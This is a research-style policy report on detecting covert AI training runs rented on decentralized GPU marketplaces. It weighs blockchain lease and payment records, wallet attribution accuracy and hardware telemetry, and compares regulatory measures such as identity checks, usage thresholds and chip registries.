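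The company that runs Console has each user's login and billing details and could be ordered to produce them. It may also have the file describing the job. According to Akash Network's *api reference*, when a developer rents through Console's programming interface, Console records this file and uses it to prepare the provider's instructions. For people who use the website, most such information has been kept in their own browsers, according to the roadmap. Akash plans to move it to the company's database by the end of 2026, so an order to the company would then yield more information.

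Renters with their own wallets now have a separate website, Console Air. It is planned to have no email sign-up or card billing, and the company plans to keep no account information beyond what anyone could work out from the blockchain. A legal order for the company's records on one of these renters would probably reveal little that isn't already public.

### Marketplaces that publish less

io.net pays its providers under a separate formula, so a payment to a provider doesn't show which customer used the machine, or whether any customer did. A customer's card payment leaves no public record, while a payment in USDC or IO tokens is recorded publicly as a transfer between wallets. The company bills the customers and runs the software on the machines, so it should be able to match customers to machines.

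Render destroys, or "burns", tokens in response to customers' payments. Daodu mentions that Render has moved its token to Solana, where anyone can see how many tokens the network burns and when. But if one burn covers many jobs, it shows only their total cost. An investigator would need the network's job records to divide that total among customers and identify the machines they used. Even a separate burn for each job would not show the hardware unless the network published a job record with it.

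Render and Akash both burn, or destroy, tokens to pay for work. The main difference is that Akash also publishes a lease for each rental. Without a lease or similar record, a burn is evidence of little more than customer spending.

A transfer of Nosana's token, NOS, could be a customer's payment, a reward or a purchase by an investor. The network's monthly updates don't show which, because they describe the network as a whole. The quickest way to find out what Nosana makes public would be to rent one machine and see which details of the job appear in a block explorer. Until someone does this, Nosana's use of a blockchain is not enough reason to assume that its records are as detailed as Akash's.

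Vast.ai keeps its rental records private. A blockchain could show that somebody bought $5,000 of Vast.ai credit through a payment firm, but not whether the customer has used the credit yet, or whether it was for H100s or gaming cards. Vast.ai's records include data traffic, which Akash's public leases do not.

### Public, private and unrecorded

The table shows where an investigator could find four basic facts about a rental. "Company" means the marketplace company holds the information, or must hold it to bill its customers, and could be ordered to produce it. "Unconfirmed" means an analyst should check a known rental before relying on the public record.

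| Marketplace | Amount | Hardware | Counterparties | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, renter's own wallet | Public | Public | Public, as wallet addresses | Nobody records it |
| Akash, by card | Rent public; card charge with the company | Public | Wallets public; renter's account with the company | Nobody records it, but the company may have the job file |
| io.net | Company; payments in USDC or IO also public | Company | Company | Nobody records it |
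| Render | Burned tokens public; cost of each job unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nobody records it |
| Nosana | Token transfers public; cost of each job unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nobody records it |
| Vast.ai | Company; credit bought with cryptocurrency partly public | Company | Company | Nobody records it |

The last column is the same throughout because a marketplace can match machines, charge rent and pay providers without knowing what the customer is doing. The closest thing to a record of purpose is usually the instructions the renter sends to the provider. On Akash, these include the software to run, its settings and any passwords needed to download it, according to *Providers & Leases*. The provider holds these instructions, which do not appear on the public ledger.

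An Akash provider can also have logs from the running software, which renters read through the provider's system. The guide sets no retention period, so an investigator should probably ask for the logs while the lease is still active. Even then, the provider may not see much, because since July 2026 renters have been able to request confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a running program from the machine's owner.

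Akash also has no field that groups one renter's leases with several providers into a single training run. Someone who uses one wallet to rent from ten providers might be training one model or running ten websites. Two wallets may also belong to the same person, so a provider could in principle be its own customer.

### Rewards to providers are not rent

Customers pay rent to use a machine. The network gives providers tokens, called rewards, for connecting a machine or keeping it available, and may do so even when no customer has used it. Rent and rewards can look alike on a blockchain because they often arrive in the same wallet and in the same token.

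Counting both rewards and customers' payments as demand can greatly overstate it. On Chutes, rewards were at least 20 times as large as customers' payments, so providers received at least 21 times what customers paid. Wu had to combine several networks' dashboards with analysts' reports to separate rewards from revenue, so one public ledger is unlikely to be enough.

On io.net, neither the payments to providers nor the burned tokens equal what customers spend. If the company burns between half and all of the revenue left after it has paid its providers, then

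revenue is between P + B and P + 2B,

where P is the value of the payments to providers and B the value of the tokens burned. With payments of $70,000 and a burn of $15,000, customers spent between $85,000 and $100,000. The formula fails when revenue doesn't cover the payments. There is then nothing left to burn, and the payments to providers are larger than customers' spending.

An analyst who adds up every entry in Akash's own payment system can also overestimate how much renters spent on computing. Suppose a renter buys $1,000 of credit, spends $600 of it on computing and converts the other $400 back into AKT. The public entries for these three transactions add up to $2,000. If the provider receives its rent in ACT and then converts it to AKT, the total rises to $2,600.

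The provider's conversion would also look much like the renter's refund, since both turn ACT into AKT. Checking whether the wallet appears on leases as a renter or a provider would tell them apart.

Orders and bids are no better as a measure of demand. Several providers may bid for the same job. According to *Resource Reclamation*, the system also automatically posts a new order when a renter closes a lease without closing the whole job, so a customer who changes provider can be counted twice.

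Akash relies less on rewards than Bittensor does, but this may change. Its Homenode scheme already rewards people who supply GPUs from home, and Akash's roadmap sets a target of the end of 2026 for a broader incentive system. If that system launches, an analyst who measures demand by the AKT arriving in providers' wallets would overstate it by more than today.

Even genuine revenue can be misleading if customers paid in a token. Akash earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in the following quarters. Wu attributes part of that decline to a fall in the price of AKT, so dollar revenue probably exaggerates any drop in how much computing customers rented. GPU-hours calculated from the leases avoid this problem because token prices and rewards do not affect them. For io.net and Vast.ai, an investigator would have to get GPU-hours from the companies'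 billing records.

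## Whether the records would reveal a training run

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would be hard to miss on Akash's public ledger, because the rent would be about 11 times what all of Akash's customers now spend. On a larger platform, the same run could look like ordinary spending. An investigator who noticed the payments would still have to find out who held the wallet and what the machines were doing.

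### Training bills compared with marketplace revenue

At November 2026 prices, a 100-day training run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $30,000 a day, and one of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $470,000 a day. The table compares these costs with the latest figures for customer spending on three platforms.

| Platform | Customers' spending per day | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
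| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | $2,800 | 11 times as much | 167 times as much |
| io.net, February to October 2025 | $49,000 | 61% | 10 times as much |
| Bittensor, first quarter of 2026 | $478,000 | 6% | 98% |

The lower estimates of $2 million and $32 million assume a price of $2 an hour, which reduces these ratios by about a third. The $2 million run would cost 7 times Akash's revenue over 100 days and 4% of Bittensor's. The $32 million run would cost 114 times Akash's revenue and two thirds of Bittensor's. Akash's revenue has shrunk, so the larger run would stand out more today than in early 2025. Akash was then earning about $1 million a quarter, and the run would have cost nearly 30 times its revenue.

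To spot a training run, an analyst has to look at spending rather than the number of leases. TokenPost reports that Akash's customers opened 43,540 new leases in the first quarter of 2026 and that 583 were active on average. Spending works out at less than $6 per new lease. A developer renting 440 H100s in servers of eight would add only 55 leases, but each would cost about $57,000 over 100 days. Within days, the developer would be at the top of a list of wallets ranked by spending.

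The Bittensor figure is the least certain of the three. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor Just Earned $43M in Real AI Revenue* (2026) describes the $43 million as fees for running models, for training and for data services, so only part of it can be compared with machine rental. The total also looks high. The news site BeInCrypto reports a record of $22,000 a day for Chutes, which Wu calls the leading sub-network. That is about $2 million a quarter, so earning $43 million would take about 22 sub-networks of that size. If the true total is lower, a training run would stand out more than the table suggests.

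Spreading a training run over several marketplaces would make it harder to detect from payments, though it could still stand out on a small one. If a developer divided the $30,000 a day equally among the three platforms, spending would rise to more than four times its usual level on Akash, but by only 20% on io.net and 2% on Bittensor. Akash's revenue fell by 45% in one quarter for ordinary reasons, so an analyst could not infer anything from a 2% rise on any platform.

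An authority with billing records from all three companies or networks could add the parts back together. The larger run would nearly double their combined revenue. The smaller would add 6%, or 58% if the authority left out Bittensor. But the authority would see three medium-sized customers instead of one large one unless it knew that the accounts belonged to the same person.

Heavy spending is not suspicious in itself. AkashML, Akash's service for running AI models, was processing 1.7 billion tokens (here, pieces of text) a day in early 2026, according to Javed. If a popular chatbot moved to Akash, spending could jump as sharply as it would for a covert training run.

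### Grouping wallets

To identify a renter, analysts usually start by working out which addresses belong to the same person. The methods come from Bitcoin, where wallet software commonly spreads one person's money over many addresses. A single payment can draw on several addresses, and each requires a signature made with its key, so analysts assume that one party controls them all. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls this assumption the common-input heuristic and describes it as the most prominent rule for grouping addresses.

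A Bitcoin payment uses up the whole of each sum it draws on, so the payer gets change back, often at a new address. An analyst who can tell the change from the payment can also add that address to the payer's group. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that Bitcoin does not label change, so analysts have to guess with rules of thumb, and that researchers have little data to check those guesses against. The only earlier test it cites dates from 2015 and covers 37,585 wallets.

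One wrong guess can join two whole groups of addresses. This happens, for example, when a service combines several customers' money in one transaction. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* describes a program that looks for such mistakes. It learns the usual pattern of transactions around each address and picks out links between addresses whose patterns do not fit together.

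The common-input rule is much less useful on Akash. A wallet on Akash, Ethereum or Solana has a single running balance, and a payment normally comes from one wallet. Analysts of these blockchains look at which wallet first funded another and whether several wallets send money to the same exchange account. On Akash they can also check whether one wallet has paid into another's escrow. Each of these links has innocent explanations, since friends, colleagues and customers also send each other money.

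### From a wallet to a name

Even if wallets are grouped perfectly by owner, the owner is anonymous until somebody connects one of the wallets to a person. Companies such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell lists of addresses they have linked to exchanges, shops and criminal services. They can identify an exchange's addresses, for example, by opening an account there and making a small payment.

On Akash, an investigator would start with the lease, which gives the renter's wallet, and then find the transfer that supplied that wallet's AKT. If the transfer came from an address that Chainalysis lists as belonging to an exchange, the investigator can ask the exchange which customer made the withdrawal. If it came from another self-hosted wallet, the investigator has to trace that wallet's funding too, and the link to the renter becomes weaker because the two wallets may belong to different people.

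A stablecoin issuer is less likely to know the payer's name, but if it freezes the coins, a holder who wants them back has to come forward. According to Akash Network, its renters paid $806,726 in USDC and 1.9 million AKT in 2025. Since March 2026, renters have bought their credit with AKT, so a stablecoin now appears earlier in the payment trail, if at all.

### How accurate attribution is

The best test of a commercial product used the records of three criminal services that police had seized. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the addresses in those records with the ones Chainalysis had attributed to each service. One service, BestMixer, mixed customers' cryptocurrency to hide its origin, and the other two were illegal online markets. The table gives the results as reported in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026).

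| Seized service | Share of its addresses that Chainalysis had found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | 95% | 0.11% |

When Chainalysis names a service, it is very probably right, but the lack of a name is weak evidence. According to Marrinan, tracing companies leave out anything they are not almost certain of because their police customers need evidence that will hold up in court. The companies may also give investigators information that they never put in the product. Lubbertsen and colleagues found that coverage changed over time, and adding a second tracing company showed that their results were hard to generalise.

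The basic grouping rule does much worse without this caution. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the common-input rule, also called the multi-input heuristic, on addresses that European cryptocurrency firms had reported to the authorities as the law requires. Among the reported addresses alone, the rule never merged two firms, and it joined 71% of the address pairs that belonged to the same firm, though one large firm accounted for most of those joined pairs.

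When Müller and colleagues looked at the complete groups, including addresses that no firm had reported, precision (the share of a group's addresses that belong to the firm) fell to 0.36, and recall (the share of the firm's addresses that the group contains) fell to 0.44. For some firms the rule failed almost completely. If firms had left some of their own addresses out of their reports, the true precision would be higher, but that would not explain the low recall.

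These tests concern services with large numbers of addresses. A GPU renter may have only one or two, so grouping errors matter less. But tracing companies have had years to study exchanges and illegal markets, and they have little reason to label an unknown renter's wallet. Identifying the renter would therefore depend mainly on whether the money came from an exchange that will disclose its customer's identity.

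Courts can accept this kind of evidence. In the prosecution of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, another mixing service, the court admitted Chainalysis's evidence even though the rival firm CipherTrace, according to Marrinan, described blockchain tracing as more of an art than a science. Müller and colleagues warn prosecutors and judges not to assume that grouping is equally reliable for every firm.

Attributions can also change or be disputed. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that the stablecoin issuer Tether appeared to doubt a finding by Chainalysis and TRM Labs about one wallet. It also notes that tracing companies have large contracts with some of the cryptocurrency businesses they are supposed to watch.

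### Russian intelligence and its server bills

One of the best-documented investigations of cryptocurrency payments for servers concerns the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016. In July 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the indictment, officers spent the equivalent of more than $95,000, mainly in bitcoin, on servers, website names and other services. They allegedly used false names and hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase. No trial has tested these allegations, but they are unusually specific.

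The investigators matched emails to payments on the blockchain. One email account, "gfadel47", received hundreds of payment requests from about 100 other accounts. On or about 1 February 2016, it received a request to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin to a particular address. A payment of that amount to that address appeared on the blockchain shortly afterwards, so the investigators could identify it with little guesswork.

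Purchases that looked separate could be linked because the bitcoin came from the same source. A bitcoin mining operation paid to register dcleaks.com, a website that published stolen documents. It also sent new bitcoin to an address that paid for servers and website names used in attempts to steal passwords. In March 2016, officers used another bitcoin address to buy access to a private network, through which they later logged into the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0", the supposed hacker. They spent the rest of the bitcoin at that address on a Malaysian server for dcleaks.com. They used false names for both purchases, but the shared address connected them.

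The sum was about a twentieth of the cheapest training bill, $2 million, so investigators can trace payments much smaller than a covert developer's. But in this case they had a crime, suspects and the suspects' emails to work from, and many of the payments had gone through American payment companies. They did not find the officers by searching the ledger for unusual server payments.

Investigators can also start from the seller. When the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals, it published one of the company's cryptocurrency addresses. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* reports that the address had received more than $350,000 and regularly sent money to exchanges and payment firms. These firms can help identify the company that sold the servers. To trace the customers, investigators have to go through the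 incoming payments one by one, as they would for a GPU provider.

### Where tracing fails

Investigators can follow cryptocurrency from wallet to wallet, but they cannot identify who is behind a wallet if no firm can or will connect it to a person. Alona Katz, who leads the cryptocurrency unit of the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, told ICIJ that her team often traces stolen savings to services in Ukraine that exchange cryptocurrency for cash. The tracing tools do not show which business runs the service or where it is, so the team has nobody to question.

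Other trails lead to an exchange in a country that does not cooperate, to a service that pools many people's money, or to a miner who earned the coins rather than buying them.

An exchange could also correctly name a customer that is not the developer. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game*, which reproduces parts of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the Brisbane servers, quotes the broker Derek Aw as saying that even he might not know who the buyer really was. Aw and others said that Chinese AI companies often rent through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. If an exchange identified such a subsidiary, the investigator would need company records, not a ledger, to find its owner.

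Tracing also takes time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes* reports that the people behind Media Land, another company accused of renting servers to criminals, were charged after a seven-year investigation. Much of that time may have had nothing to do with payments. Still, the training run in these estimates lasts 100 days, so an authority could easily learn the renter's name long after the model was finished.

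### Why a payment does not reveal its purpose

Providers charge for the machine and the time, so at the going rate, eight H100s for 30 days cost about $17,000 whether the customer trains a model, runs a finished one (inference) or renders a film. The lease has the same fields in all three cases. Few people would pay for H100s just to render a film, but developers use them for both training and inference, so the choice of chip doesn't show which of those two a customer is doing.

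The length of a lease is more informative. If 583 leases are active on average and customers open 43,540 in a 90-day quarter, the average lease lasts

583 × 90 ÷ 43,540 ≈ 1.2 days.

A 100-day lease is very unusual on Akash. But companies that run a chatbot or a website also rent machines for months, so a long lease suggests a serious customer, though not necessarily one training a model.

Investigators can learn more from a group of leases than from any single one. Suppose one wallet, or several that seem to have the same owner, rents 55 servers with the same type of chip within a few days, keeps them around the clock, and gives them all up in the same week. A single large training run would look like this. A chatbot company usually needs more machines as its customers increase and fewer at night, but it might still reserve a fixed number, so the pattern is a good reason to investigate but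 doesn't prove that training took place.

Network traffic would help distinguish training from running a chatbot. Low-communication training sends large bursts of data between the same sites at regular intervals, about every 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1. A chatbot sends a steady stream of much smaller messages to many different people. Akash's ledger doesn't record traffic, so an investigator would have to get this data from the providers.

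### What providers can measure

A provider's machines already produce data that can distinguish training from other work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a policy paper on cloud companies, argues that these companies could probably use the technical data they collect for billing and managing their machines to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Later experiments support this. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine kinds of reading once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU. They made 1,404 recordings of training, inference and other work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A program trained on some of the recordings classified the rest with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.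 The readings do not reveal the model or the data, and collecting them does not slow the machine.

The difference arises because training has to work out how to correct the model as well as run it. The correction takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, and so uses more energy. Deliberate disguise can blur the difference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, each time testing the program on a family that was new to it. Detection stayed at 90% or higher for 15 of them, but accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%.

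The results are less reliable for the mix of hardware on a marketplace. Programs that learned from one data-centre chip were more than 90% accurate on another, but those that learned from consumer cards were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A marketplace would need examples from every kind of card its providers offer.

Measurements from an external instrument are harder to fake than readings from software the machine's owner controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of measurements. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. A renter who used these disguises would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours, which would raise the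 $47 million bill to between $65 million and $153 million and make the spending more conspicuous.

The probe requires physical access to the machine and probably someone on site. That is realistic for a broker with 300 servers in one building, but not for dozens of small providers in different countries. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one chip, so the method may need adjusting for other chips.

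An authority could check a whole building for training by measuring its electricity supply. A long run gives the authority many chances to detect it, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows. In one experiment, where the operator was trying to hide the training, the paper's detection test caught 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. In another setting, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% after a day. Over a day, it gave a false alarm in about 0.15% of runs without training, although some other kinds of work resemble training closely enough to set it off.

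No single provider can tell how large the run is. A server with eight H100s performs about 2.7 × 10^22 operations in 100 days, less than 3% of the limit in the proposed treaty. Even an owner who is sure the customer is training a model might have no reason for concern, because thousands of people train small models lawfully. The investigator has to combine the provider's readings with the leases that show how many other servers the same wallet is renting.

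*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as developers get more out of models at the inference stage and as the two kinds of work become more alike. The two already overlap in reinforcement learning, as in INTELLECT-2, where machines that only generated text did about 80% of the computing. A provider who measured one of those machines would correctly conclude that it was doing inference, even though it was helping to train a model.

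### False alarms when screening every renter

A test that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms if covert training is rare. The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 2,000 large renters across all marketplaces and two of them are training covertly. A test catches 90% of covert renters and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it flags

2 × 0.90 = 1.8 covert renters

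and

1,998 × 0.05 = 99.9 innocent ones.

Only 1.8 of about 102 flags are right, or one in 57. If each flag took a week to check, one investigator would need about two years for all of them.

| Test | Covert renters flagged | Innocent renters flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1.8 | 99.9 | 1 in 57 |
| Error rates from Rahman and Tajdari | 2.0 | 61 | 1 in 32 |
| Wrong flags cut from 5% to 0.5% | 1.8 | 10 | 1 in 7 |
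| Second, independent test of everyone flagged | 1.6 | 5 | 1 in 4 |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of the recordings their program labelled as training were training. That is much better than one in 32, but training made up 62% of their recordings, whereas covert developers are 0.1% of the renters in this example. Their program also flags training whether or not it is covert. If 300 of the innocent renters were openly training models, it would flag nearly all of them, and only about one flag in 177 would point to a covert developer.

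A second test on everyone the first one flags helps a great deal if the two tests make different mistakes. But lease length and power readings might both flag the same innocent company that trains a model every month, and then the improvement would be smaller than in the table.

False alarms are a much smaller problem on Akash itself. Its customers together used an average of 84 GPUs at a time in the first quarter of 2026, so an analyst checking every wallet with 100 or more H100s would have had almost no wallets to check, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would have stood out. False alarms become a serious problem only when an authority screens larger platforms, or many platforms together, where hundreds of customers rent on that scale.

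### Starting from a suspect

The same test is far more useful when an investigator already has a suspect. If other evidence makes it an even chance that a particular company is hiding a training run, a flag raises the probability to

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

Suspicion might come from a former employee, a supplier's invoice, or a model that the company could not have built with the computers it says it owns.

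An investigator who has the company's name can also trace its payments forwards, starting from its accounts at exchanges. An exchange can list the addresses to which the company withdrew cryptocurrency. If one of those wallets appears on Akash, the ledger shows every lease it has held, with the chips, dates and providers. The investigator can then ask those providers for their power readings, traffic and logs. Investigators in the GRU case worked in much the same way, having learned from the emails which payments to look for.

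This route depends on finding a link between the company and at least one wallet, and it works best on Akash. If the payments lead to io.net or Vast.ai, the investigator needs the company's billing records. Akash's public leases will still be available years later, but a provider may delete its logs and readings within weeks. A slow investigator could therefore identify exactly which machines the company rented but be unable to find out what it used them for.

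## Measures to close the gap, and their costs

An investigator who finds a large rental on Akash's ledger still needs the renter's name, and needs the provider's readings before the provider deletes them. Governments could try to secure both in advance. The table compares five measures that act on the rental or the payment.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | What it would reveal | Cost to honest users | Where it would fail |
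|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on large renters | Marketplace companies | The renter's name and owners | Documents on file, which can leak | Akash's program, which no company operates |
| Record-keeping by providers | Owners of the machines | The kind of work a machine did | Slightly higher prices | Providers in countries without the duty |
| Reports of large rentals, added up | Companies, reporting to a government office | One customer's total across platforms | Less privacy for medium-sized customers | Accounts that nobody can connect |
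| Action by exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Both kinds of firm | The name behind a wallet | Mistaken matches and freezes | Coins from other sources |
| Monitoring of public leases | A government office or research group | Size, dates and providers of Akash rentals | Almost none | Marketplaces that publish no leases |

### Identity checks on large renters

A marketplace company could rent a few GPUs to anyone with an email address and ask for identity documents only when a customer's total rentals pass a set amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates checks like this as feasible in the near term because they are technically simple for any one company. The checks it describes cover a customer's name, owners, key staff and stated purpose. The owners matter because AI companies often rent through subsidiaries.

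Renters who want to stay anonymous could avoid identity checks at Console by using Akash's program instead, and no government can order the program to check passports. Checks at Console alone would therefore mostly identify people with little reason to stay anonymous.

Akash's providers could close part of this gap, since their software selects which orders to bid on. A law could forbid them to serve a wallet above the threshold unless a recognised company had checked its holder and issued a certificate, which would not have to make the holder's name public. The provider's software could look up the wallet's other leases on the public ledger, so even the owner of a single server could apply the rule. If one company certified all of a renter's wallets, it could also count them together towards the threshold. But providers in countries without such a law could still serve anyone.

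### Choosing a threshold

The threshold could be a number of GPU-hours in any 12-month period, converted to H100-equivalents. Without the conversion, an hour on a gaming card would count as much as an hour on an H100. A dollar threshold would be awkward because rental prices have moved by almost half within a year.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an earlier proposal in which cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. The limit in the proposed treaty, 10^24 FLOP, takes about 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s. A threshold of 250,000 is a little over a third of that:

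250,000 × 1.43 × 10^18 ≈ 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A customer would reach it by renting 29 H100s for a year, at a cost of about $740,000 at November 2026 prices.

The smallest of the three runs costed earlier uses 440 H100s, or 10,560 GPU-hours a day, so it would pass the threshold on day 24 of 100. The run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would pass it on the second day, and the 10^26 run within about two hours. Even if the smallest run were spread over a year, it would pass the threshold after about 87 days.

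The marketplaces don't publish how large their customers are, but their revenue puts an upper limit on the number of large ones. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price used earlier for these revenue figures, a customer at the threshold would spend $500,000 a year. Akash was earning about $1 million a year in early 2026, enough for two such customers. io.net was earning about $17.9 million a year in 2025, enough for 35.

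| Threshold in GPU-hours | H100s rented all year | 10^24 run passes it | 10^25 run passes it | 10^26 run passes it | Most renters affected on Akash and io.net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 3 | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 | 377 |
| 250,000 | 29 | Day 24 | Day 2 | Day 1 | 37 |
| 2.5 million | 285 | Never | Day 16 | Day 1 | 3 |

The last column assumes that every dollar came from customers exactly at the threshold, so the true numbers are almost certainly much lower. For example, if half of io.net's revenue came from customers who rented more than 250,000 GPU-hours, and they averaged 750,000 each, there would be only six of them.

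The count omits Vast.ai and Aethir. Aethir claims more than 150 clients and partners on its marketing page, *Decentralized GPU Compute*. Even if 150 of them were large renters, the total for Aethir, Akash and io.net would be below 200.

The middle threshold looks best of the three. The lowest would identify the smallest run three weeks earlier but could affect ten times as many customers, and the highest would miss that run. Most customers above 250,000 would be running chatbots or training models openly, so without other evidence, a report should lead only to a question about what the machines are for.

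### Adding up rentals across companies

The same threshold of 250,000 GPU-hours would work much less well if each provider counted only its own machines. If every site in the three runs belonged to a different provider, each provider would supply about 131,000 GPU-hours to the smallest run, 247,000 to the middle one and 267,000 to the largest, so only the largest run would reach the threshold. Adding up a customer's rentals across providers therefore matters more than the exact threshold.

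io.net and Vast.ai can do this for their own customers because they send the bills. Adding up rentals across several marketplaces would require a central office that receives reports from all of them. Kryś and colleagues suggest that authorities might also detect a divided run from the amount of data a group of machines exchanges and the network addresses it contacts, but they expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

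A central office would reduce customers' privacy in a way the table of thresholds doesn't show. If companies reported only customers above 250,000 GPU-hours, the office would miss a customer who rented 100,000 from each of three companies. To catch such customers, companies would have to report much smaller rentals, perhaps from 25,000 GPU-hours. The office would then hold the names of up to 377 renters from Akash and io.net in order to find at most 37 whose combined total reached 250,000. It could limit the harm by deleting the records of the rest.

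*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a weaker measure in June, a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This could work for a cloud company that sees a customer's whole rental. But the owner of one server in a covert training run would probably have no suspicion to report, and the bill is not aimed at runs by domestic developers.

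### Records that providers could keep

Providers could be required to keep their machines' readings and logs for a year, so that they would still be available to a slow investigation. Storage is not a serious obstacle. If a provider saved nine readings a second at four bytes each, as in the experiments by Rahman and Tajdari, one GPU would produce about 1.1 gigabytes a year.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of billing and hardware records as possible today, because cloud companies already collect them to run their businesses. The main weakness it identifies is that each company's records cover only its own machines. Marketplaces have a second weakness, because some GPU owners would keep poor records or none. A platform could withhold payment from those owners, but a government would struggle to inspect thousands of homes with a few gaming cards each.

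Exempting home machines would leave only a small gap. An RTX 4090 that runs all year supplies about 1,500 H100-equivalent GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the threshold. Exempting every small business would be a mistake, because 55 owners with one eight-GPU server each could together supply all the compute for the smallest run.

### Exchanges and stablecoin issuers

An authority could send exchanges a list of the Akash wallets above the threshold and ask whether any customer had withdrawn cryptocurrency to them. Akash's revenue allows for only about two customers of that size, so the list would be short. This would be far less intrusive than the rule on self-hosted wallets that FinCEN withdrew in October 2026, which would have covered large transactions whatever they paid for. But training a model is not a financial crime, so a legislature might have to give the authority the power to ask. Exchanges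 would find no match if the coins had passed through another wallet first or had come from a miner.

Stablecoin issuers can do less. Circle can freeze the USDC in a renter's wallet, but not the computing credit the renter has already bought on Akash. A renter of 440 H100s who had paid $900,000 in advance could keep training for another month. If the wallet had been attributed to the wrong party, a freeze would cut off an innocent business from its money. Issuers are therefore better placed to block later payments, once a court has identified the wallet, than to find the renter.

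### Monitoring the public leases

Monitoring Akash's ledger needs no new legal powers. A small team could keep a copy of the leases, convert them to H100-equivalent GPU-hours and rank the wallets every day. It could also check how many machines the marketplaces really have. Wu considers independent measurement of this kind a prerequisite for sound policy.

Renters would lose little privacy, since their leases are already public, though some would reasonably object to a government keeping a permanent ranking of them. The larger problem is that the monitoring works only as long as Akash publishes its leases. If the monitoring drove customers away, Akash would have a commercial reason to publish less.

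### Measures that do not depend on payments

Rahman's 2026 study of distributed training, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the most detailed comparison of other measures. Rahman imagines a developer who buys chips and divides them among many small sites to avoid having to register them. The table gives Rahman's ratings of how well each measure would work against a private developer and against a government. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has tried most of these measures on AI training.

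| Measure | Against a private developer | Against a government | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of sites with a lot of memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
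| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would hurt ordinary households and there are too many connections to audit. Monitoring by internet providers works poorly because almost all traffic is encrypted and low-communication training generates little traffic.

**Chip registry.** Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap an AI chip. Rahman rates this highly because training across many sites wastes some computing, so the developer needs more chips than in a single data centre and has more to hide. The chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light,

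distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

A reply within 4 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. Many chips already in use lack the firmware for this check and could not be upgraded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a built-in meter to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

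A chip registry would be less effective against renters, because a marketplace's chips could all be registered, in the right place and in the hands of their lawful owners while someone else used them for covert training. The registry would still give the authorities a list of providers on whom they could impose other duties, and it would expose marketplaces that exaggerate their capacity.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman wants a whistleblower programme for unauthorised training, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports has passed the Senate, would do the same for violations of chip export controls.

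Renting removes the need for much of this workforce, because the providers install and maintain the machines. A covert renter might need only a small team of engineers. But the providers could become informants if they knew what to look for. The reward would also have to be large enough to be worth claiming. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a similar scheme there would pay at most $100,000 to $300,000 for each one.
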